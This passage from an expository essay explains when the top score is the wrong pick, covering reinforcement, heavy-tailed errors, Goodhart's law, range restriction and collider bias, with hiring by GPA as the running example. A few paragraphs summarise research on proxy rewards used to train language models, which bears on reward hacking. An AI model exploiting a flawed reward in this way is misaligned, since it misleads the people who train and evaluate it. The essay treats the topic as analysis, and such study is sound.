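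### When nobody can see which scores are reliable

An employer can count the courses on a transcript to gauge how precise a grade average is. With sales records, hit songs or company profits, it is often unclear how much luck could affect the result, and an extreme result is then a clue that luck could affect it a lot. Denrell, Fang and Liu (2015) explain in *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* that organizations with highly variable performance are more likely to produce extreme performance, good or bad.

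*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) shows that unequal precision can make expected ability fall as performance rises. Its main mechanism is reinforcement, in which early success makes later success more likely. A classic model is an urn that starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The final share of red balls is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, although neither colour had an advantage at the start. If each draw adds several balls, the final share tends to be near one of the two extremes.

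In Denrell and Liu's model, the strength of reinforcement differs between settings, and the person judging the results does not know how strong it was. An example simpler than theirs shows how the reversal happens. Suppose each salesperson visits ten customers in one town. Half the salespeople are able and persuade a customer 60 per cent of the time, while the others manage 40 per cent. In half the towns, customers decide separately. In the other half, everyone copies the first customer, so a salesperson makes either ten sales or none.

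A salesperson with nine sales must have worked in a town where customers decide separately, and has a 96 per cent chance of being able. A salesperson with ten sales almost certainly worked in a copying town, where the record reflects a single customer's decision, and has only a 60 per cent chance of being able. An employer should therefore prefer the salesperson with nine sales. The order also reverses at the bottom, where a salesperson with no sales has a 40 per cent chance of being able, compared with 4 per cent for one with a single sale.

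Expected ability never falls as the score rises, whatever the mix of abilities in the population, if the scores meet the monotone likelihood ratio condition. The condition is that the odds of an abler person getting a given score, relative to a less able person, never fall as the score rises. Normal errors with equal variance satisfy it. The salespeople's scores violate it, because the odds rise from 11 to 1 at eight sales to 26 to 1 at nine, then drop to 1.5 to 1 at ten. Errors that are occasionally enormous can also violate it, even when their distribution is the same for every option.

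### What the reversal needs

For the highest score to be the wrong choice, the judge must be unable to tell the settings apart. If the employer knew which towns were which, ten sales would be at least as good a sign as nine in the towns where customers decide separately, and ten would beat none in the copying towns. Denrell and Liu (2021), in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, give the example of an industry known to have strong network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Everyone there already expects lucky gains to lead to further gains, so a very large market share is not further evidence that market share is unreliable, and the 2012 argument does not apply.

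The best choice also depends on how often skill alone produces a perfect record. Suppose only one town in a hundred copies its first customer. A salesperson with ten sales is still less likely to be able than one with nine, at 74 per cent compared with 96, because even able salespeople very rarely persuade ten separate customers in a row. But if able salespeople persuaded 99 per cent of customers, most perfect records would come from skill. The chance of ability would then be 99.5 per cent with ten sales and 98.3 per cent with nine, so the top performer would again be the best choice.

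A moderate difference in reliability, even when hidden, may not make the higher score the worse choice. Suppose half the transcripts cover five courses and half cover forty, and the employer cannot see which are which. The expected true average is then 3.58 for a 3.8 and 3.66 for a 4.0, so the higher GPA is still the better choice. The gap in precision is larger in the charity simulation, and hiding which programmes are well measured produces a reversal there. A programme with an estimate of 225 has an expected true value of 86, but one with an estimate of 340 has an expected true value of only 80, because the chance that it is well measured drops from 30 to 6 per cent. Above 340, nearly every programme is poorly measured, and expected value rises again by about a fifth of each further increase in the estimate. The reversal lowers the expected value by only six lives. The larger loss is that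 an evaluator gains almost nothing by choosing a higher estimate between 200 and 400.

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting a big hit can be a sign of poor judgement. Someone whose forecasts swing wildly will predict extreme outcomes more often than a careful forecaster, and so will sometimes be the only person to foresee one.

### Evidence from songs and films

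Pop music shows a pattern like the one in the 2012 model. Among 8,297 acts on the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008, those that reached a position between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to get no higher than about 40 to 45. The next single's position also depends on luck and publicity, so it is an imperfect measure of talent, but an executive deciding whom to sign would care about the position itself.

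*When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* also describes experimental evidence that reinforcement can be strong. In a 2006 web experiment, Salganik and colleagues let eight separate groups of participants listen to and download the same 48 songs. When the site displayed popular songs prominently, early popularity strongly affected the final ranking, and a song with middling independent quality ratings came first in one group.

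With strong reinforcement throughout a market, Denrell and Liu's 2021 model produces a different reversal, in the middle of the range. A poor product that gets lucky early can reach a medium market share, but its quality keeps it from growing further. A good product reaches the top if it is lucky early and gets stuck with a smaller share than the lucky poor product if it is not. Medium sellers can therefore be worse on average than products that sell less, even though the best sellers are the best products.

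They found this pattern in cinema sales of action and adventure films. Average viewer ratings first rose with sales, then fell, then rose again among the biggest sellers. Dramas, which open in far fewer cinemas and so depend less on an early push, showed no dip. Ratings are a rough measure of quality, because people choose which films to see and rate. Still, a studio that used sales to judge the quality of action and adventure films would be wrong to prefer a middling seller to a weaker one, though it could reasonably rely on sales to pick out the biggest hits as good films.

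## What happens when errors are occasionally very large

In the previous section, high scores misled employers because luck affected some candidates more than others. If a few errors are very large, the candidate with the highest score can be the wrong choice even when every candidate faces the same risk of error.

### One faulty file in a thousand

Suppose an employer gives applicants a test with no maximum score. Ability follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test measures ability perfectly, except that a clerical mistake adds 6 to the score in one in 1,000 files, at random. Across all applicants, score and ability still have a correlation of 0.98. The table shows who passes as the employer raises the cut-off.

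| Cut-off | Applicants above it, per million | Share of them with a faulty file | Their average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23,700 | 4% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 2,350 | 43% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 97% | 0.19 |
| 6 | 500 | almost 100% | 0.80 |
| 8 | 23 | almost 100% | 2.37 |

Of a million applicants, only about 32 have an ability above 4, but about 977 of the 1,000 with faulty files score above 4. An employer with this cut-off hires almost only people with faulty files, whose ability is close to average because the mistakes occurred at random. Lowering the cut-off to about 2.4 raises the average ability of the people hired to 2.43.

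Average ability starts to rise again at a cut-off of about 4.3. Nearly everyone who passes at that level has a faulty file, and the highest scorers among them are the ablest. But the employer would need a cut-off above 8 to do better than with one of 2.4, and only about 20 applicants in a million would pass it.

The same thing happens to an employer who hires the top scorer. With 100 applicants, the top scorer's expected ability is about 2.27, compared with 2.51 if no files were faulty. With 1,000 applicants it drops to about 1.4, because 63 per cent of pools that size contain at least one faulty file. It is about 1.5 with 10,000 applicants and reaches 2.5 with 100,000.

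The reversal is clearer in individual scores. An applicant who scores 3.5 has an expected ability of 3.38, but one who scores 5 has an expected ability of −0.96, because almost everyone with a 5 has an ability of −1 and a faulty file. An employer choosing between these two should hire the applicant who scored 3.5.

No error in this example exceeds 6, so anyone who scores above 100 has an ability above 94. The average ability of those above the cut-off therefore rises towards infinity as the cut-off does. This is of little use to an employer whose cut-off is 4, and the theorems below need the same caution because they also describe such limits.

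### Heavy and light tails

The theorems depend on how quickly large errors become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if

e^(sx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0

The exponential factor grows as the probability of exceeding x shrinks, so the condition means that this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In a light-tailed distribution, it shrinks at least as fast as some exponential curve.

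The normal distribution is light-tailed. Fewer than 1 per cent of values above 4 standard deviations are also above 5, and only about 0.007 per cent of those above 9 are also above 10. If errors instead follow a power law in which the probability of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x³, a large error can easily be larger still. About 51 per cent of values above 4 are then also above 5, and about 73 per cent of those above 9 are also above 10.

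One of the theorems needs a slightly stronger property. A distribution is subexponential if, for two independent draws X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞

The 2 appears because either of the two draws could exceed x by itself. In a subexponential distribution, this is practically the only way for the sum to become very large. With normal errors, a very large sum is much more likely to come from two moderately large draws. For two standard normal draws, the ratio is already about 11,000 at x = 6. Power laws are subexponential, and so is the log-normal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normal.

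Strictly speaking, a score with a maximum can't have a heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded quantity as effectively heavy-tailed if it can take sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. A GPA capped at 4.0 is unlikely to meet these conditions, but sales figures or estimates of a charity's impact easily can.

### When strong selection gains nothing

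Kwa and colleagues mainly study a penalty that developers use when they train language models on an imperfect reward. The rewards they measured looked light-tailed. Their Theorems 5 and 6 use a simpler model, in which someone accepts every option whose score exceeds a threshold t. This model also applies to the employer. Both theorems assume that the true value V and the error X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

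Theorem 5 applies when X is subexponential and has a sufficiently heavier tail than V. The exact condition is that, for some p greater than 1,

t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞

The expected true value of the accepted options then returns to the average of the whole population:

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V]

At a high enough threshold, the employer does no better than by hiring at random.

The proof covers three ways an option can pass. An option with an ordinary true value needs an error of about t. A heavy tail is nearly flat that far out, so an option slightly above average is hardly more likely to pass than one slightly below, and selection barely changes the mix of true values in this group. An option could also pass with a moderately large true value and a moderately large error, but this combination is much less likely than one huge error. Finally, an option could pass on true value alone.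 Such options are rare, but each adds about t to the total true value, so they could still raise the average. The condition on the tails rules this out by making true values that large rarer than huge errors by more than a factor of t.

Kwa and Drake Thomas had already presented the idea in a LessWrong post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), which compares the most likely ways to reach a high total. If V and X are both standard normal and add up to 6, an even split of 3 and 3 has about 8,000 times the probability density of 6 and 0. If their densities are instead proportional to e^(−√|x|), which is heavy-tailed, and the total is 100, then 100 and 0 has about 63 times the density of 50 and 50. A high score then comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error. The two cases are equally likely if the tails are equal, but if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, the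 score nearly always comes from error.

If true value instead has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, the expected error among the top scorers returns to its ordinary average, and their scores need almost no correction. An employer in a field where a few people achieve hundreds of times as much as everyone else could therefore take an extreme record more seriously than the normal model implies.

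Theorem 6 covers light errors, such as normally distributed ones. It requires the probability of an error above t + 1, divided by the probability of one above t, to approach zero as t grows. If V has no upper limit, the expected true value of the accepted options grows without limit as the threshold rises. An applicant with one extra point of ability needs one point less luck, which makes passing much more likely when the threshold is high. Exponential errors fall between the two theorems, because needing one more point of luck always reduces the chance of passing by the same factor.

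Commenters on the post objected to the word "catastrophic" for an outcome that is merely no better than chance. The reply was that the word alluded to "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model that loses an old skill completely while learning a new one. A follow-up post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), shows that independent errors can't make a cut-off worse than chance. Among applicants with an error of +2, for example, those who pass a cut-off of 5 have an ability of at least 3, so their average ability is at least as high as that of the whole +2 group. The same holds for every other size of error, and therefore for everyone who passes.

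The expected ability of −0.96 is for people who score exactly 5, while the average ability of 0.29 is for everyone who scores above 5, so the two figures are consistent.

### Weak and strong Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same model but look at the correlation between score and true value within the selected group, such as the top 1 per cent by score. They call the result weak Goodhart if this correlation approaches zero as selection becomes stricter, and strong Goodhart if it becomes negative. Under strong Goodhart, someone choosing from within the group should tend to prefer lower scores.

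They prove results for several combinations of true value and error:

| True value | Independent error | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Correlation falls towards zero very slowly, while expected true value keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Correlation reaches zero and expected true value stops rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Correlation becomes negative, then returns to zero, while expected true value rises and then falls back to the unselected average |
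| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | Correlation becomes negative |

The negative correlations arise because, under a power law, errors that pass a higher threshold exceed it by more on average. Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, the cut-off is 10, and the density of errors falls as 1/x^3.5. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and errors that large exceed 9 by 6 on average, for an average final score of 16. An option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10, and errors that large exceed 10 by about 6.7 on average, for an average final score of about 16.7. Among options that pass the cut-off, those worth 0 therefore have a higher average score than those worth 1.

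El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for power-law errors: if the overall correlation between score and true value is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is about half of the options when ρ is 0.9, and about 14 per cent when it is 0.99. The rule comes from calculations for very small errors, so it does not carry over to hiring, where a correlation of 0.3 would give an impossible threshold of more than 300 per cent of the applicants. Even with heavy-tailed errors, selection may become counterproductive only at much smaller fractions than the rule implies. In one of their examples, where both quantities follow power laws, the correlation among the selected options turns negative only when the chooser accepts about one option in four million.

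They also computed the expected true value when true value is uniform and the error is log-normal. It seemed to rise, fall and then rise again to a new high, but they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, it cannot last, because log-normal errors are subexponential and so, by Theorem 5, the expected true value must eventually return to the average.

The correlation between score and ability within the selected group can be misleading about how well selection works. In the faulty-file example, applicants who score above 3 have a fairly high average ability of 1.89, but the correlation among them is −0.65. Among those who score above 4, the correlation is +0.54, even though their average ability is only 0.19. Nearly all of the applicants above 4 have the same mistake in their files, which leaves their order unchanged but makes them a poor group to hire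 from.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) therefore bases its definitions mainly on expected true value. Goodhart's law is weak when expected true value never rises above some level below its maximum, however strict the selection, and strong when expected true value falls to its minimum. The paper adds a "benign" form for cases like the normal model, where the correlation within the group disappears but expected true value keeps rising. By these definitions, the uniform true value with power-law error is a weak case, because expected true value ends up at the average rather than at the minimum.

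### Firms with lasting luck

*When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates 50 competing firms to show how a heavy tail can affect selection that takes place in many small steps. Half of all new firms are skilled, and a firm's performance is its luck, plus 1 if it is skilled. In each period, the worst 10 per cent of firms leave and new ones replace them. The researchers ran each version of the model 10,000 times.

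In the first version, a firm draws its luck once and keeps it. With normally distributed luck, the share of skilled firms rises over time. With luck from a Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, the share rises at first but then falls back almost to its starting value of 50 per cent, so firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

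This happens because the bar for survival keeps rising as weak firms leave. The following table, calculated from the model's assumptions, shows the share of skilled firms among those above different bars when skilled and unskilled firms start out in equal numbers.

| Performance above | Skilled share with normal luck | Skilled share with heavy-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
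| 5 | 99% | 55% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 53% |

A moderately high bar removes many unskilled firms. If luck is heavy-tailed, one extra point from skill hardly matters at an extremely high bar, because luck of at least 10 points is almost as likely as luck of at least 9. If luck is exponential, the skilled share is 73 per cent at every bar from 1 upwards.

Denrell and colleagues prove that the skilled share returns to 50 per cent if and only if luck is long-tailed. Luck is long-tailed if, for any fixed y, the probability that it exceeds x + y divided by the probability that it exceeds x approaches 1 as x grows. Theorem 5 covers many more kinds of true value, but this earlier result gives the exact condition for two skill levels.

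They also explain the decline by looking at which firms fail next. Suppose the bar is at 10. The surviving unskilled firms have luck above 10, and the surviving skilled firms have luck above 9. With heavy-tailed luck, a larger fraction of skilled than unskilled firms are only just above the bar, so skilled firms are more likely to fail when it rises. Unskilled firms with mediocre luck already failed in earlier periods, while skilled firms with the same luck survived.

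In the second version, every firm draws new luck in each period, and the skilled share keeps rising even with the heavy-tailed distribution. A firm that survives 100 periods has passed 100 separate tests, and passing the early ones, which have moderate bars, is good evidence of skill. When luck is permanent, surviving 100 periods amounts to passing one test with a very high bar.

The decline is fairly robust. It also appears when a firm's luck accumulates from period to period, if enough firms leave each period, and when new firms sometimes copy the skill of survivors. It appears even when no firms exit, if strong firms grow and weak ones shrink. It does not appear when the bar stays fixed.

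Whether the decline matters depends on what the observer wants. The average performance of the surviving firms keeps rising, because permanent luck is a real advantage to the firm that has it, so an investor who wants high performance should still prefer the top performer. A manager who wants practices to copy would do better to study firms with good but less extreme results, because nobody can copy the top performers' luck.

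### When the error depends on the true value

All these results assume that error is independent of true value. In a review published below *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy praises the mathematics but finds this assumption implausible. People usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy works in familiar conditions and fails in unfamiliar ones. For example, a smile on a human-looking face ordinarily indicates a happy person, but it would not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. This kind of failure is unlike random noise, which affects good and bad options alike.

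The post acknowledges that independence is unrealistic. Its example is that more ambitious plans for making AI safe are likely to have larger effects, good or bad, and to be harder to evaluate. In the comments, its authors explain that they assumed independence to study the regressional mechanism on its own. Earlier work had already shown that optimising for the wrong goal can do harm, and they found it more interesting that selection can fail even when the error is independent of true value. They still consider extremal Goodhart more important overall.

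This is a good defence of the theorems as a demonstration that heavy tails are enough to make selection fail, but it gives an employer no reason to assume independence in practice. Random clerical mistakes come close to being independent, while many other errors do not.

The favourable result for light-tailed errors can also fail when the errors depend on ability. A comment under the post gives a counterexample, which Kwa and colleagues repeat in their paper. In the employer's case, ability is standard normal, and the test is exact for anyone more than one standard deviation from the mean. Everyone else gets a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The errors are unbiased and light-tailed at every level of ability.

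With a cut-off of 4, those who pass have an average ability of only about 0.32, compared with about 0.98 if the test were equally noisy for everyone. Measuring the best applicants more accurately makes the selected group worse because only mediocre applicants can now pass by luck, and they far outnumber people with a true ability above 4.

The comment and the paper both give 0 as the limit of average ability for extremely high cut-offs. The correct limit is 1, because among applicants whose scores contain error, those with an ability just under 1 need the least luck to reach the cut-off. The main point still holds, since average ability approaches a fixed limit, whereas Theorem 6 would have implied unlimited improvement. If only applicants between −0.1 and 0.1 had noisy scores, the limit would be 0.1.

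Majka and El-Mhamdi reach a more reassuring conclusion for light tails, but they prove it only for true values and errors that are jointly normal. In that case, the expected true value of the selected options keeps rising with the cut-off m, approximately as

E[V | U > m] ≈ m · (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2Cov(V, X))

Their result requires true value to vary more than error, which makes the numerator positive. The variables in the counterexample are not jointly normal, so the two findings are compatible.

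The covariance changes how much correction a score needs. Suppose Var(V) is 3 and Var(X) is 1. With independent errors, the fraction is the shrinkage factor of 0.75. If the covariance is +1, so that abler people tend to get more positive errors, the fraction falls to 0.67. If the covariance is −1, the fraction is 1, and the employer doesn't have to correct high scores.

When errors depend on the true value, selecting above a cut-off can also do worse than chance. Suppose the clerical mistakes in the first example still affect one file in 1,000, but only among applicants of below-average ability, perhaps because the records system mishandles repeated courses. Applicants who score above 4 then have an average ability of about −0.56, so the employer would do better to hire at random.

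El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that stricter selection can lower the expected true value of the selected options without limit. In their worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance for every option, but extreme errors are more common among worse options. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which true value can't fall below zero and worse options tend to have larger errors. Expected true value then shrinks towards zero as selection becomes stricter. If the density of errors falls as 1/x³, doubling a high cut-off reduces expected true value to about a quarter. A lighter error tail makes the decline faster in this example, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine how harmful selection is.

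### Where regressional Goodhart becomes extremal

The faulty-file example fits two categories in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, though the employer's decision is the same under either. It is regressional because the same random error process applies to everyone, regardless of ability. It also looks extremal, because a score of 2 nearly always reflects ability but a score of 5 nearly always reflects a mistake, so the relationship between score and ability is different at the top.

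The case is more clearly extremal when high scores come from options for which the measure no longer works. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what the system has shown them. The designer chooses among 100,000 versions of the system, using a measure that underestimates this drift. Measured and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8 across all versions. The version with the highest measured satisfaction scores 61,099, but its true satisfaction is 986. The best version has a true satisfaction of 56,539. Measuring the chosen version again in the same way would produce the same score, because the error comes from a wrong assumption about the user, not from luck.

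## What the records on hiring by grades show

Earlier examples assumed a correlation of 0.3 between GPA and job performance. Personnel researchers call this correlation the validity of grades, and they often measure it by comparing employees' grades with supervisors' ratings of their work. The most useful estimates come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

### How well grades predict performance

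Early reviews disagreed about whether grades predict later success. *College Grade Point Average as a Predictor of Adult Success* (Bretz, 1989) found no overall relationship, although grades did predict success in business and teaching. *Meta-Analyzing the Relationship Between Grades and Job Performance* (Roth, BeVier and colleagues, 1996) found an average correlation of 0.16, which rose to the 0.30s after correction for distortions in the data. The correlation depended most on when the research was published and how long after graduation performance was measured, with grades predicting less as more years passed since graduation.

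*Making the grade?* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2024), the newest meta-analysis, reports an average correlation of 0.21 between grades and job performance across 114 samples. This is a third lower than the 1996 estimate, but the two estimates contain different corrections, so the difference does not by itself show that grades have become less predictive.

The 0.21 is corrected only for errors in measuring performance. Two supervisors' ratings of the same employees typically correlate at only 0.5 to 0.6. This noise lowers the observed correlation between grades and performance, so researchers divide it by the square root of the correlation between raters. If the raters' correlation is 0.6, the 0.16 from 1996 also becomes 0.21. Further corrections raise it to the 0.30s, so these averages are not evidence that grades have become less useful.

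Given GPA's validity of 0.21, applicants in the top 1 per cent by GPA would on average perform about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants. Nearly three in ten of them would still perform below that mean.

Validity also varies a lot between settings. Van Iddekinge and colleagues estimate that it lies between 0.04 and 0.37 in the middle 80 per cent of cases. At 0.04, the top 1 per cent by GPA would perform only 0.1 standard deviations above average, compared with 1 standard deviation at 0.37.

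Employers can influence where in this range the validity falls by choosing which grades they use. Validity reached the 0.30s and 0.40s when researchers used grades from courses in the student's major, or from practical courses that assess behaviour the job requires. Grades from official transcripts also predicted performance better than grades applicants reported themselves. An employer hiring an accountant would therefore do better to use the accounting grades on an official transcript than the overall GPA on a CV.

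### The dispute over range restriction

The correction for range restriction is the most disputed. To make it, researchers need to know how widely scores varied among applicants and among the people hired, but often they know only the spread among those hired.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that the usual way of filling this gap has made many selection methods look better than they are. Meta-analysts took the ratio between the two spreads from the few studies that had data on applicants and applied it to all the others. But most of the other studies tested people whom the employer had already hired by some other method, which reduces the spread of test scores much less. If an employer hires the top half of applicants by test score, the standard deviation of the scores falls to 60 per cent of its original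 value. If the employer instead selects on a measure that correlates 0.5 with the test, it falls only to 92 per cent.

In one European meta-analysis of mental ability tests, the ratio used in the corrections was available for only 20 of 120 studies, and about 78 per cent of the studies covered current employees. The corrections raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62, whereas Sackett and colleagues put it at 0.40. Their estimates for most selection methods are 0.10 to 0.20 lower than earlier ones. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, had the highest validity, at 0.42. Sackett and colleagues acknowledge that they had used the flawed methods themselves and taught them to students.

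Sackett et al. (2022) recommend making no correction for range restriction in studies of current employees, because they expect any resulting underestimate to be small. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) dispute this advice in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. Philip Roth also worked on the 1996 and 2024 meta-analyses of grades.

Data on employees could greatly underestimate how well grades predict performance among applicants, because hiring can shrink the correlation much more than it shrinks the spread of grades. Suppose GPA correlates at 0.21 with performance among applicants, and an employer hires the top tenth using a process that correlates at 0.5 with GPA and 0.42 with performance. Among those hired, the standard deviation of GPA is only 11 per cent lower, but its correlation with performance falls to 0.04. This happens because the employees with low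 grades are mostly people who impressed the employer in other ways, so they perform better than other applicants with low grades would have.

The 2024 estimate of 0.21 is not corrected for range restriction, so the validity among applicants is probably higher. Estimating how much higher would require knowing how the employers in those 114 samples chose their staff.

### Luck, lenient marking and the ceiling on grades

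Researchers judge how well a GPA measures academic ability by its reliability, the correlation between two separate measurements of the same people. If only luck changes from term to term, reliability equals the shrinkage factor. In the earlier transcript example, GPAs from two five-course terms would have a correlation of 0.48, and a forty-course transcript would have a reliability of 0.88.

Removing the remaining luck from such a transcript would raise its validity only from 0.21 to 0.22. Most of the error therefore lies between academic ability and job performance. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns against assuming that correlation is transitive. Even if GPA tracks academic ability closely and academic ability is somewhat related to performance, GPA can still predict performance poorly.

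Grades also reflect some traits besides ability that employers want. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* cites a finding that high-school GPA correlates at 0.32 to 0.40 with general mental ability and at 0.32 with conscientiousness.

A reliable GPA can look like a better measure of academic ability than it is. A department that marks generously does so every term, so its students' grades are consistent but too high. *The Rise and Rise of Grade Inflation*, an article on the recruiting website ERE, charts grades at Yale from 2010 to 2023. It reports that As make up more than 80 per cent of grades in the humanities but less than 65 per cent in economics, mathematics and chemistry. If all the remaining grades were Bs, the average GPA would be above 3.8 in the humanities and below 3.65 in the other three subjects.

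Differences this large can make the candidate with the higher GPA the wrong choice. Suppose a history graduate has a 3.9 where the average is 3.8, and a chemistry graduate has a 3.85 where the average is 3.65. If the two departments' students are equally able and their GPAs vary equally, the chemist is the better student. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Job Candidate’s GPA* describes research in which people making selection decisions failed to compare a candidate's GPA with the average at the candidate's school, and so favoured candidates who had benefited from easy grading. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that grades predict performance better in samples that include applicants from the same university or the same major, as one would expect if differences in marking add error.

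Grade inflation causes a further problem because GPAs can't rise above 4.0. Suppose GPAs have a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and inflation then adds 0.5 to each. The ranking would stay the same if there were no cap, but with one, about 16 per cent of students finish with exactly 4.0, compared with 0.4 per cent before.

An employer with 200 applicants would now find about 32 of them tied at the top. Without the cap, the top applicant's GPA would be about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while a random pick from the 32 would average 1.5. With a validity of 0.21, the new hire's expected performance falls from 0.58 to 0.32 standard deviations above average.

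A cap keeps lucky students from rising above 4.0. Its effect is almost the opposite of the heavy-tailed errors in the previous section, where a few enormous errors lifted mediocre applicants above everyone else. If all the applicants faced the same marking standards, those with a 4.0 are still the best group to hire from, but their GPAs don't help the employer choose among them. Just below the cap, the ranking depends on rare slips. A student with 39 As and one B has a GPA of 3.975 and ranks behind everyone with 40 As, even if the B came in a hard course.

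### How many employers screen by GPA

The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) regularly surveys American employers about hiring new graduates. In its Job Outlook 2026 survey, run in August and September 2025, 42 per cent of employers said they screened applicants by GPA, down from 73 per cent in 2019. NACE's *Employer Use of Skills-Based Hiring Practices Grows* attributes part of the decline to employers screening for specific skills instead.

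The decline seems to have stopped. According to NACE's *Nearly Two-Thirds of Employers Use Skills-based Hiring Practices for New Entry-level Hires*, the share fell to a low of 37 per cent in 2023 and was 46 per cent in the Job Outlook 2025 survey. However, slides from NACE (2025) give 38.1 per cent for 2025. The 2026 survey found 42 per cent, but it had only 183 respondents, so even with a random sample that figure could be off by about 7 percentage points either way. The changes since 2023 may be noise, but the fall since 2019 is much too large to be noise.

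Employers who use a GPA cut-off rarely hire on grades alone. NACE says they first apply the cut-off and then look at each remaining candidate's major and experience. Among employers who screen by GPA, 96 per cent also consider the applicant's major and 87 per cent consider internships in their industry, according to the University of Oregon's *2026 Job Market Trends Every Student Should Know* (2025). This mix of criteria makes it hard for an employer to tell from its own hires whether grades matter.

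### Google's statement and the people already hired

In a June 2013 interview with *The New York Times*, Laszlo Bock, then head of personnel at Google, said the company's internal data showed that grades were useless for hiring, except for a slight correlation with performance among new graduates. Google had long asked applicants for transcripts and GPAs, but Bock said it now asked only those who were just a few years out of university. His statement has been widely quoted as an argument against hiring by grades, but he gave no sample size, correlation coefficient or description of how Google had measured performance.

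The exception for new graduates fits the finding that grades predict performance less well as time passes. The rest of the statement is hard to assess because Google could compare grades with performance only among people it had hired, and it had used grades to help choose them.

A small example shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Suppose applicants get a score of 0, 1 or 2 for their grades and another for their interview, and all nine combinations are equally common. Their later performance is their grade score plus twice their interview score. The employer doesn't know this formula and hires everyone whose two scores add up to at least 2.

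| Grade score | Average performance of all applicants | Interview scores of the people hired | Average performance of the people hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 or 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0, 1 or 2 | 4 |

Among all applicants, each extra point for grades goes with one extra point of performance. Among employees, grades don't predict performance, because people with poor grades got the job only if they interviewed very well. If interviews counted three times as much as grades for performance, employees with the best grades would perform worst, averaging 5 compared with 6 for those with the lowest grades.

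Statisticians call this collider bias. A collider is something that two causes both influence, in this case the decision to hire. Grades and interview scores are unrelated among applicants but negatively related among the people hired on a combination of the two. Selecting on GPA alone has a different effect, called range restriction, which weakens a positive correlation but doesn't turn it negative.

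The effect is strong enough to matter with realistic figures. Suppose that among applicants, GPA correlates 0.21 with job performance, a structured interview correlates 0.42, and the two are uncorrelated with each other. The employer weights them equally. If it hires the top-scoring half of applicants, the correlation between GPA and performance among those hired is about 0.01. If it hires the top tenth, that correlation is −0.07, while the interview's is still 0.23.

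An employer with these records should give GPA half as much weight as the interview, which would raise the average performance of new hires from 0.78 to 0.82 standard deviations above that of applicants. Ignoring grades and hiring on interviews alone might seem reasonable given the records, but it would lower the average to 0.74. With the better weights, GPA would have a correlation of only 0.04 with performance among employees, and the company would need records on about 2,000 people to distinguish that from zero. An employer that uses grades well should therefore expect a correlation near zero among its employees. A clearly negative one suggests that it gives grades too much weight.

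Google's data may have contained this pattern, or grades may really have had little value for experienced engineers. The interview doesn't contain enough information to tell. *Does college GPA predict future job performance?*, a post by HR Avatar, which sells hiring tests, responds to Bock by citing John Hunter and Frank Schmidt's meta-analyses of selection methods. Those meta-analyses can't settle the question either, and they include estimates that Sackett and colleagues later revised downward.

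A company has no performance records for the applicants it rejected. It could fill part of this gap by collecting applicants' grades but hiding them from the people who decide whom to hire. Sackett and colleagues mention studies that hid scores on an American aptitude test in this way. Grades then can't directly influence the decision, but the company still has no performance records for applicants who fail the interview. To get those, it would have to hire some applicants at random.

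Even a perfect estimate of validity would not show whether applicants with a 4.0 perform better than those with a 3.8, because a correlation summarizes the whole range of scores in one number. In the faulty-file example, the correlation was 0.98 among all applicants, even though those who scored 5 were much worse than those who scored 3.5. The cap on grades makes that failure unlikely, but lenient departments and short transcripts could still make the highest GPAs less reliable than those just below them.

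### What a stricter cut-off gains and costs

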